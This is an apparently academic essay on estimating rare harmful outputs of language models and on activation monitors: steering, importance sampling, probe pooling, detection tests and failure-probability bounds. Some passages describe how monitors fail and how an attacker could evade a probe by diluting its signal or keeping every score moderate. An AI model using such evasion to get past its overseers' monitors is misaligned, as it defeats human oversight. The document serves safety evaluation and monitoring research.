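### How long the steering has to last

The method has a setting that bears directly on the question of decisive tokens. The steered model writes the first $k$ tokens of an answer, and then the original model writes the rest. After the switch, both models give the same probabilities, so the correction for the bias involves only the opening tokens:

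$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)} = \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

Angell and colleagues used 10% of the requests to choose the switch point, the steering strength and a third setting that mixes the two models' probabilities. They searched for the values that produce answers best matching the original model's distribution of harmful answers. Once $\psi_t$ is close to 1, harmful answers follow the original model's probabilities, so steering after that can only make the match worse. An early switch would therefore suggest that the opening tokens determine the outcome.

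The paper does not state which switch point the search selected. An early one would be weaker evidence than it seems, because steering errors accumulate. Suppose each steered token adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.3 to the logarithm of the correction. The effective sample size would then be about 41% of the actual number of samples after 10 steered tokens, and about 0.01% after 100. With a crude steering method, the search would therefore favour an early switch even if later tokens mattered. A late switch would be more informative, because it would mean that the benefit of steering later tokens outweighed the added error. Either way, all requests shared one switch point, so it would describe them only on average.

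Llama-3.1-8B gave two sampled answers to a question about how to forge an identity document, and they diverged within a few words. In one, the model refused with "I can't provide information", and in the other it began "I can provide you with general information". The second answer warned that forgery is illegal before giving steps, so the model may have passed another point where it could have stopped.

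### Extreme text from a small story model

Dorman and colleagues studied complete texts in TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it writes something very hard to read, which they treat as a stand-in for unwanted behaviour. Their measure was the automated readability index,

$$4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43,$$

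which roughly tracks the school grade a reader needs. Every completion had 100 tokens and continued the same opening about a rhinoceros.

They applied exponential tilting to whole completions, based on their index. Like MHIS, the method samples by a random walk, but through completions instead of prompts. Each step cuts the current text at a random position, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the result based on how the index changed. They repeated this with ten tilt strengths in each direction and combined the samples to recover the original probabilities.

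The method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, but measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower. The distribution was strongly non-Gaussian, which Dorman and colleagues attribute to correlations between tokens. Doubling the number of steps still changed the estimates in the far tail substantially, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

Many of the most extreme texts were highly repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros gets a friend called "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" then repeats dozens of times. A hypothetical story with 160 characters in 40 words and 4 sentences has an index of 2.4, and adding one 100-character word made of "ru" repeated 50 times raises it to about 13.6.

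This is one large jump if we count by word, but 50 equal contributions of about 0.2 each if we count by token. The model also gave these texts high overall probabilities, which suggests that each further "ru" was easy to predict once the repetition had begun. The decisive event may therefore have been the few tokens that started the loop. Dorman and colleagues did not break the probabilities down by token, so this is an inference.

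The random walk may have made repetition look more important than it is, because strongly tilted walks often got stuck in repetitive text. It is also poorly suited to failures that begin in the opening tokens. Changing the fifth token of 100 requires a cut within the first five positions, which happens about 5% of the time. The model then rewrites nearly the whole text, usually producing something ordinary that the walk rejects.

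A similar difficulty arises when the judge only labels answers safe or unsafe, because tilting requires a score that can rise gradually. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing the label with a substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. This helps if harmful answers build up through texts with intermediate scores, but much less if a single token separates a safe answer from a harmful one.

### Copying the promising beginnings

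Liu and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that samples every token from the original model. It generates thousands of answers in parallel and, at regular checkpoints, sorts the partial answers into groups. It then copies answers in small groups, drops some from large groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. If a group with total weight 0.001 grows from 10 partial answers to 1,000, each copy has a weight of one in a million. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

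This estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the partial answers. Better groups only reduce the noise, and the best ones would put together partial answers with similar values of $\psi_t$.

The main test used a larger TinyStories model and measured how often a classifier labeled a 20-token continuation as toxic. The method followed 14,336 partial stories, with a checkpoint every four tokens. Liu and colleagues repeated this 40 times for each way of forming groups. The table gives three results for a prompt about a girl who finds an old cabinet. A gain of 2 means the method needs half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

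| How the method formed groups | Average estimate | Gain over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | $2.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.38 |
| By final-layer activations at first, then by toxicity from token 8 | $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.16 |

The reference value, $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, is uncertain by nearly 30% because it comes from about a million ordinary samples, of which only about 13 were toxic. The gains are therefore more informative than small differences in accuracy.

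Sorting by toxicity alone did worse than ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the classifier measures how toxic a text already is, and many beginnings that lead to very different endings get similar scores. The activations helped because they carry some information about where a story is heading before the words show it. So beginnings that looked equally harmless already differed in their risk of a toxic ending.

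The size of the gain is also weak evidence that the risk rises in sudden jumps. If the risk grew by the same factor in each of the five stretches between checkpoints, and the method could recognise and copy the right beginnings perfectly, each stretch would be a one-in-ten event and the gain would be nearly 2,000. If the whole rise happened within one stretch, there would be no promising beginnings to copy before it, and the gain would be about 1. The observed gain of 2.16 is much closer to the second case. The evidence is weak because a poor grouping would also keep the gain low.

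Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. In the three categories they report in the main text, the version guided by activations came closest to the reference values, which ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. These events are too common for the method to show much advantage over ordinary sampling. For the disinformation request, the estimates varied between runs by about 0.5 percentage points, as they would with 1,024 ordinary samples.

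The new method has a more distinctive benefit when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues reused the old samples but lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability to about $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. Two methods, including Angell's, had biased their sampling towards the original event, which can miss other kinds of harmful answers. Their estimates were around 60% too low, while those from the versions of the new method were within about 15% of the true value.

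### Drift over a conversation

In a conversation, the sum extends over turns as well as tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, but they sketch how to apply importance sampling to a dialogue. The correction for a conversation is the product of the corrections for each of the model's turns. A simulated user has to write the user's turns, because the user's next question depends on the model's previous answer.

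Because of this product, long conversations take many more samples to study. The number needed grows with the average squared correction, and these averages multiply if the turns are independent. If the average is 3 for each turn, it is about 59,000 for ten turns. Estimating the risk of a slow drift over many turns would therefore require a steered model that stays very close to the original on each turn.

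Whether drift is gradual depends on how strongly the model returns to its usual behaviour. Let $d_k$ measure how far it has moved towards harmful behaviour after turn $k$, and suppose

$$d_k = \rho\,d_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k,$$

where the pushes $\varepsilon_k$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. In a long conversation with $\rho < 1$, the squared-weight rule for Gaussian sums gives the latest turn an average share of $1 - \rho^2$ of any extreme value, and each earlier turn has $\rho^2$ times the share of the one after it. If the model forgets half of its deviation each turn, the latest turn supplies 75% of the excess. If it forgets only 5%, the latest turn supplies about 10%, and the failure builds up over dozens of turns. With no forgetting at all, each turn of a 30-turn conversation supplies about 3%.

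If the pushes were heavy-tailed instead, one turn would usually cause the extreme value, even when pushes decay slowly. At 5% decay per turn, half of a large push remains after about 13 turns, so the harmful answer might come long after the message that caused it. Recording $d_k$ over the turns before each failure could show whether it rose steadily or jumped.

A long exchange can also produce a harmful completion without any drift. If a user repeats a request in 20 fresh conversations, each with a $10^{-4}$ risk of a harmful completion, the chance of at least one is about 0.2%.

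Reasoning models also extend the sum, because they write a long chain of intermediate text before the answer. This text may be thousands of tokens long, so the token that decides whether the answer is harmful could come well before the answer begins. Angell and colleagues explain how their estimator would apply to these models, but they did not test any.

### Most of the risk may lie in a few prompts

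A deployed model receives many different prompts, so its overall risk is an average over them:

$$R = \sum_c \pi(c)\,Q(c),$$

where $\pi(c)$ is how often users send prompt $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to it. The same question arises for this sum. Many prompts might each contribute a little, or a few might contribute nearly everything.

Angell and colleagues found that $Q$ can differ greatly between prompts that mean almost the same thing. They asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the table compares each model's estimated risk on the original wording with its estimated risk on the most harmful rewording.

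| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

If users chose all 26 wordings equally often, the average risk for Phi-4 would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the risk of the original wording. A developer who tested only the original wording would miss almost all of that risk.

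Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so the result needed a check with new samples. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt by ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of these requests with the original wording and to 61% with the most harmful rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

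The very low estimates are harder to trust. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and checking it by ordinary sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers. If the steered model rarely produced the kinds of harmful answer that this wording elicits, the true risk could be much higher and the gap between wordings smaller.

Even a moderate spread in $Q$ concentrates the risk in a small share of prompts. Suppose $\log_{10} Q$ is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the median risk is $10^{-6}$. The average risk is then about 14 times the median, and the riskiest 1% of prompts account for about half of the total risk. A test set of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from that riskiest 1%.

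To predict the worst prompt in deployment, Angell and colleagues use the fraction $F(\tau)$ of test prompts whose risk is at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ independent prompts from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed $\tau$, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it. The researchers pooled 7,725 rewordings, measured $F$ on a random 30% and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the worst cases among new wordings of familiar requests, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of request. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any risk higher than the highest one in the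 test set.

Jones and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how the worst risk grows as a model receives more prompts. According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones's team applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to a much larger deployment.

After suitable rescaling, the maximum of many independent draws can approach only three families of distribution: Fréchet for power-law tails, Weibull for certain bounded quantities, and Gumbel for many tails in between. A good Gumbel fit would not show that the risk is spread over many prompts, because the Gumbel family covers both light tails such as the Gaussian and some subexponential tails such as the lognormal, for which an extreme sum comes mostly from its largest term. $Q$ can't exceed 1, so any such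 pattern must eventually fail.

The forecasts also depend on how harmful answers arise token by token. According to Angell and colleagues, sampling took too much compute for Jones and colleagues, so they replaced $Q$ with the probability of a specific answer written in advance. If that answer is harmful, its probability can't exceed $Q$, but it can be far lower. A fixed answer of 50 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, even if all harmful answers together have a probability of $10^{-4}$. A short fixed opening would be a better substitute if nearly all harmful answers began with it. If they began in many different ways, a prompt could look safe by this measure even though the model gave harmful answers with other openings.

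## Detecting one strong signal or many weak ones

A monitor scores a model's activations as the model runs and raises an alarm when they look harmful or unusual. If a failure comes from one large deviation, the monitor can watch for a single extreme score. If it comes from many small deviations, every score may look ordinary, and the monitor has to combine them correctly.

### Three tests on 10,000 scores

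Suppose a monitor computes 10,000 feature scores for each input, and on harmless inputs these are independent standard normal variables. It could use one of three rules, raising an alarm when the largest score, the sum of the scores, or the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold. The threshold for each rule is set so that 1% of harmless inputs trigger the alarm.

Now suppose that a failure raises every score by 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of 100 and rises by 1,000, or ten standard deviations, so a test on the sum catches almost every such failure. The maximum test, with its threshold of 4.75, sees its alarm rate rise only from 1% to 1.6%. The sum of squares rises by 100 on average, about 0.7 of its standard deviation of 141.

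If a failure instead raises a single score by 8, that score almost always exceeds 4.75, but the sum moves by only 0.08 standard deviations. The table shows the share of failures that each test catches.

| Test | Every score rises by 0.1 | One score rises by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| Signed sum | nearly 100% | 1.2% |
| Sum of squares | 5% | 3% |

The signed sum does well in the first case because all the shifts are upward. If half the scores rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, the sum doesn't move. Giving a weight of −1 to the scores that fall restores the full shift of ten standard deviations, but there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible patterns of signs. Trying them all would produce a very high sum on every harmless input too. The sum of squares ignores signs, so it still moves by 0.7 standard deviations, which is too little to be useful.

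Many small deviations are therefore easy to detect if their combined direction is known in advance and hard to detect if it isn't. One large deviation is easier to find without advance knowledge, because there are only 10,000 places to check. Checking them all raises the threshold from 2.33 for a single score to 4.75.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for very rare failures. If one input in a million fails, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms for each failure. Allowing only one false alarm per million harmless inputs raises the maximum test's threshold to 6.36, but the test still catches 95% of the jumps of 8. At the same false-alarm rate, the signed sum still catches nearly every upward shift of 0.1, while the sum of squares catches almost none.

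Correlation between scores can make the signed sum much less sensitive to the failure. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 100 to about 1,000, so the shift of 0.1 in every score moves the sum by one standard deviation instead of ten. No other weighting does better here, because the shared variation and the failure move the scores in the same direction.

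Heavy tails cause a similar problem for the maximum test. If the scores followed the Pareto distribution used earlier, with $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$, the threshold would be 100, and the test would miss nearly every jump of 8. Heavy-tailed components make single big jumps a likely cause of failure, but they also produce large jumps on harmless inputs.

### How many scores have to move

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse cases between these two extremes. They consider $n$ normal scores, of which about $n^{1-\beta}$ rise by $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. A larger $\beta$ means that fewer scores move, and a larger $r$ means that they move further. The range of $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 is the sparse regime, in which fewer than about $\sqrt n$ scores move. Whether any test can detect the change depends on whether $r$ exceeds the detection boundary

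$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

When $n$ is large, the best test makes almost no errors above the boundary, and every test does about as badly as guessing below it. For every $\beta$ in the regime, the maximum test works only when $r$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$, so it is as good as any test when $\beta$ is at least 3/4 but misses some detectable signals when $\beta$ is smaller. With 10,000 scores, $\beta = 3/4$ corresponds to 10 scores that move and $\beta = 1/2$ to 100.

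In the dense regime, more than $\sqrt n$ scores move. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) proved in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the sum of squares is essentially optimal here when the signs of the shifts are unknown. If $S$ scores each move by $A$, every test becomes useless as $A^2S/\sqrt n$ approaches zero. For a shift of 0.1 in all 10,000 scores, this ratio is 1, which is around where detection starts to be possible. The sum of squares did badly in the example, but no other test could do much better without knowing the signs.

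Higher criticism is a test for the middle range, where neither the maximum nor the sum of squares works well. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 hypothesis tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every significance level $\alpha$ up to some limit and takes the largest discrepancy:

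$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{\alpha}\ \sqrt{n}\,\frac{F(\alpha) - \alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}},$$

where $F(\alpha)$ is the fraction of scores that are significant at level $\alpha$. Donoho and Jin prove that this test succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing $\beta$ or $r$. According to *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019), it is also optimal in the dense regime when the scores that move share the same shift.

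One of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000 rise by 2.04. Their theory implies that the most informative threshold is about twice the shift, or 4.08. On a harmless input, about 23 scores exceed this threshold by chance, and the shift adds about 20 more. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a test on this count would catch about 90% of shifted inputs, compared with 39% for the signed sum and 17% for the maximum. Higher criticism has to search for the best threshold, so it catches fewer than 90%.

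The theory describes very large $n$, and a real monitor may have too few scores for it to apply. For $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, which is above the boundary, Donoho and Jin calculate that the count at the best level exceeds its expected value by only 1.6 standard deviations with a million scores and by 2.3 with ten billion. For the same numbers of scores, higher criticism reaches about 2.3 and 2.5 on pure noise. Its distribution on noise also has a heavy tail, because one very significant score can dominate it, so Donoho and Jin suggest leaving out scores with a p-value below $1/n$.

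The maximum test does even worse relative to higher criticism when the scores have heavy tails. Donoho and Jin consider densities proportional to $e^{-|x|^\gamma/\gamma}$. If $\gamma = 1/2$ and about 40 of 10,000 scores shift, their formulas imply that higher criticism detects the change once the shift exceeds about 0.8, while the maximum test needs a shift of about 18. Neither result necessarily holds for correlated scores, such as a network's features. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) explains that the standard version does poorly on correlated scores because it evaluates each score separately, and develops a version that uses the correlations.

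### Probes and distances

Neural network monitors use versions of these tests. A separate alarm on each feature is a maximum test. A linear probe is a signed sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples.

How many examples of failure does a probe need? Suppose each failure moves 10,000 independent scores by 0.1, in a fixed pattern of signs that the developer doesn't know. The developer has $k$ examples of failures and enough harmless inputs to know the ordinary averages precisely. The simplest probe uses the average failure minus the average harmless input as its weights. These weights consist of the true shift, with squared length $L^2 = 100$, plus noise with squared length of about $n/k$. A new failure therefore moves the probe's score by about

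$$\frac{L^2}{\sqrt{L^2 + n/k}}$$

standard deviations. This is 1.0 with one example, 3.0 with ten and 7.1 with a hundred. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe catches about 9%, 75% and nearly 100% of failures respectively. A few dozen examples can thus make a conspiracy detectable even though no single score reveals it.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. With 1 to 10 positive examples, they compared training with an equal number of negative examples and with many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With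 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. They caution that spam is a simple concept and that the results may not carry over to new and complex forms of misbehaviour.

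An anomaly score needs no examples of failure. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. This is the sum of squares after whitening. Rotating the whitened activations doesn't change it, so it treats one large deviation and many small ones of the same total length alike. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 entries, $D^2$ averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A failure that moves the activations six standard deviations along one direction adds only 36, or 0.4 standard deviations, and the monitor would usually miss it.

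The Mahalanobis distance does better when a failure moves the activations in a direction along which they hardly vary on ordinary inputs. If the standard deviation along that direction is only 0.01, a movement of 0.3 is 30 standard deviations. This adds 900 to $D^2$, which is ten times the standard deviation of $D^2$ itself. Such a failure might consist of many small changes that break the usual correlations between features while leaving every feature within its normal range.

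### Combining scores over a long text

A probe gives a score at every token, so a monitor has to combine scores across the text. Researchers call this pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several methods. Mean pooling averages all the scores, and maximum pooling takes the highest. A compromise is to average the scores within a short moving window and take the highest average. Softmax pooling is a weighted average that gives more weight to high scores, and attention pooling learns the weights separately. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes last-token pooling, which uses only the final token.

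Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens with independent standard normal scores, and a harmful request raises the scores of 50 consecutive tokens by 2. This affects so few tokens that the prompt's mean score rises by just 0.1 of the mean's standard deviation. A test on the highest single score has a 1% false alarm rate with a threshold of about 5.6. The raised scores rarely reach that threshold, so the request increases the alarm rate to just under 2%. Averages over ten consecutive tokens have a standard deviation of 0.32, so those within the request rise by 6.3 standard deviations. A test on the highest of these averages detects the request more than 99% of the time.

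In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compare probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In all but one comparison, they trained the probes without very long prompts. They then tested the probes on long prompts full of computer code, with harmful requests inserted at the start, at the end or near the end. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested the probes on conversations that started out harmless or ambiguous and became malicious over several turns.

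| Probe and pooling | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
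| Attention within windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |

The first two rows show results for the same kind of linear probe, trained with mean pooling. Mean pooling missed nearly every long attack. Taking the maximum score instead caught nearly all of them but flagged far more harmless text. The probe in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well on long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

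Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the team set the thresholds using only short prompts. The maximum token score tends to grow with the length of the text. If token scores were independent, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would flag nearly all harmless 900,000-token prompts. Adjusting the threshold for length would reduce false alarms, but the maximum would then miss more attacks.

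These results show how to find a short harmful passage in a long text, but they provide little evidence about how failures arise. The researchers put each long attack in one place, so its signal was concentrated by design. And the probes detect harmful requests, which a model may refuse, so an alarm doesn't mean the model has failed.

Maximum pooling can also raise false alarms over a single technical term. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this by averaging scores over a sliding window, so content counts as harmful only if consecutive tokens get high scores. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. They also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the full method detected about 36% more harmful conversations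 than strong earlier probes that also score text as it appears.

Much of the method's advantage may come from something other than requiring separate pieces of evidence. The windows overlap, so one token with an extreme score raises the scores of 16 consecutive windows and can produce all eight of the highest. On chemistry tests, replacing the earlier softmax weighting with the eight-window average improved a measure that emphasises low false-alarm rates by only 1 to 2 percentage points. For Llama 3.1, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well generally made the probes worse because, according to He and colleagues, harmful evidence can lie in several separate places.

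They also warn that an attacker who knows about the monitor could add harmless text to dilute the signal, or choose words that keep every score moderate. A monitor that looks for jumps would then have to detect an attack made up of many small deviations.

### What this means for enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the hope of showing that a model is safe by listing its features and checking that none is harmful. This would work if every failure required at least one feature that is recognisably harmful by itself. Checking features individually doesn't rule out harm from a combination of weak activations.

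For example, suppose the margin of a harmful output is

$$m = -6 + 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} X_i,$$

where the $X_i$ are independent standard normal feature scores. An auditor who raises any one feature by ten standard deviations changes the margin by only 0.1 and concludes that the feature is harmless. Yet the output appears if every score rises by 0.06. Checking all pairs of features wouldn't help either, because no pair has much effect.

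The auditor could instead record each feature's small effect on the harmful output and sum them. That would reveal the dangerous direction in this example, because the margin is a known linear function of the features. This is much harder when features interact or when the harm is a long answer or a series of actions, since there is then no single margin to decompose.

A defender of enumerative safety can reply that the combination is also a direction in activation space, so it belongs on the list. This is plausible because a few directions had large effects on behaviour in the experiments on refusal and harmful personas. The earlier calculation also shows that a probe can learn such a direction from a modest number of failures if they all share it.

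Learning to detect failures is much harder when they follow several directions. Suppose there are ten perpendicular directions, each responsible for a tenth of the failures. If a simple probe is trained on 100 mixed examples, its score shifts by only about 1 standard deviation on a new failure, compared with 7 when all failures share one direction. Sorting the examples by direction and training ten probes would raise this to 3, but the developer would have to know how to sort them. The probes would still miss any direction that appears in none of the examples.

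Experiments on transfer give mixed evidence on whether harmful inputs share a direction. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to understand text written in ciphers, then applied probes from the original model without retraining them. The probes reached an AUC of up to 98.85% on the encoded text, close to the 99.90% on plain text, so the learned direction still worked when the text looked very different. But in the Gemini tests, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 9% of ordinary short attacks.

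A researcher could test the reply directly by holding out whole categories of failure. For example, they could train one probe on all features and another on only the ten strongest, using failures about chemistry and fraud, and then test both on failures about cyberattacks. If only the probe with all features detected the new failures, that would support a shared direction made up of many weak activations. If neither did, the new failures might follow a different direction, or the probes might have had too few examples to learn a shared one. Repeating the test with more training failures would help distinguish these explanations.

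## Bounds on failure probability in each regime

We can't determine how often a model fails by checking features or monitoring activations. A bound is a proof that the failure probability is below some number. How low that number can be depends mainly on what we can assume about small errors adding up in the same direction.

### Ten thousand small errors

Suppose that a margin averages −6.5 and varies only because of 10,000 independent errors, which might be small amounts of interference between features. Each error averages zero and never exceeds 0.01 in size. The model then fails when the errors total more than 6.5.

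The worst-case bound adds up the largest possible size of each error, which gives 100. It is always valid because it assumes nothing about how the errors relate to each other. But 100 is far above 6.5, so the bound doesn't rule out a failure or limit how often one occurs.

Hoeffding's inequality also uses independence. If error $i$ has mean zero and lies between $-c_i$ and $c_i$, then

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

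This is the Chernoff bound with an upper limit on each error's moment generating function. In the example, $\sum_i c_i^2$ is $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$, so the probability of exceeding 6.5 is at most $e^{-21.1}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With $n$ errors of equal size, the worst-case total grows like $n$, while the threshold from Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed probability grows like $\sqrt n$.

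Bernstein's inequality also takes the variance into account. In the form given in *Scale-free percolation mixing time* (2021), if no error exceeds $M$ in size and the variances add up to $V$, the bound is

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2(V + Mt/3)}\right).$$

This helps when errors are usually much smaller than their maximum. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.001, then $V$ is 0.01 and the total exceeds 0.72 with probability below $10^{-9}$.

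Both inequalities depend heavily on independence. As in the monitoring example, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair could raise the standard deviation of the total tenfold, here from 1 to 10. A roughly Gaussian total would then exceed 6.5 about a quarter of the time.

Hoeffding's bound for independent errors can fail even when no pair of errors is correlated. Suppose each of 10,000 errors is either 0.01 or −0.01. In 2.3% of cases, a random selection of 5,325 errors is positive, which makes the total 6.5. In all other cases, about 4,992 are positive. The errors then average zero and no pair is correlated, so checking every pair would not reveal the dependence. Yet a total of 6.5 occurs millions of times more often than Hoeffding's inequality allows for independent errors.

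### One large error among the small ones

Now suppose that one of the 10,000 errors can also be 10 or −10, each with probability $10^{-6}$. When it is 10, the total almost always exceeds 6.5, so the failure probability is about $10^{-6}$, over 1,000 times the earlier bound. Hoeffding's inequality no longer gives that bound because one error can now exceed 0.01.

Correcting the assumption makes the inequality nearly useless. If one deviation can be as large as 10, $\sum_i c_i^2$ rises from 1 to 101, and the bound on the probability of exceeding 6.5 becomes 0.81. Bernstein's inequality gives 0.39. Both bounds are far from the true value because they are calculated as if the rare jump could combine with all the other deviations.

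Counting the jump separately solves this. Either the large error occurs, with probability $10^{-6}$, or all the errors are small and Hoeffding's original figure applies. Adding the two probabilities gives a bound of just over $10^{-6}$, which is close to the true failure probability. If all 10,000 errors could jump, the bound would be about 1%.

Fuk–Nagaev inequalities apply this idea to heavy-tailed terms. A union bound, which adds up the probabilities of separate events, covers the chance that any term exceeds a cutoff $y$. A second bound covers the sum when every term is below $y$. *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011) gives a version of the second bound for independent terms with mean zero. Together they give

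$$\Pr(S \ge x) \le \sum_i \Pr(X_i > y) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha^2x^2}{2e^mV_y}\right) + \left(\frac{A_y}{\beta x y^{m-1}}\right)^{\beta x/y}.$$

Here $V_y$ is the sum of the terms' mean squares, counting only values below $y$, and $A_y$ is the sum of the means of their $m$-th powers, counting only values between 0 and $y$. We can choose any $m \ge 2$, which gives $\alpha = 2/(m+2)$ and $\beta = m/(m+2)$.

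The union bound $\sum_i \Pr(X_i > y)$ covers single big jumps, the exponential covers many small deviations, and the last expression covers several medium-sized jumps. Reaching $x$ takes $x/y$ terms of size $y$, so this ratio appears in the exponent of the last expression. Lowering the cutoff $y$ makes the last expression smaller but the union bound larger. For a Pareto tail of $x^{-3}$, a cutoff of $y = x/2$ makes the union bound eight times the probability of one jump past the full threshold $x$.

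This version has the right form, but its constants are loose. In the earlier sum of 100 Pareto terms, the probability of a total six standard deviations above the mean was about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, but the bound's exponential term alone is about 0.5, even with the best choice of $m$. Much farther out, the polynomial term is larger, and *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) notes that it falls at a rate set by the highest finite moment. The paper also covers martingale differences, which can depend on each other but must each average zero given the earlier ones.

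All of these inequalities require a value for $\Pr(X_i > y)$. Sampling alone can't establish a very small value, so it has to come from an assumption about the tail or an analysis of the network's weights.

### Small errors in compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a network is by analysing its weights. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention head and no MLP. It found the largest number by attending far more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attended to.

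Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about $2^{47}$ operations. A compact proof uses an explanation of the weights to check far fewer cases. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. A proof that used only part of the explanation took about $2^{25}$ operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A proof that used more of the explanation took $2^{21}$ operations and guaranteed 70.2%. When Gross and colleagues also avoided multiplying the network's matrices together, the guarantee fell to 28.3%.

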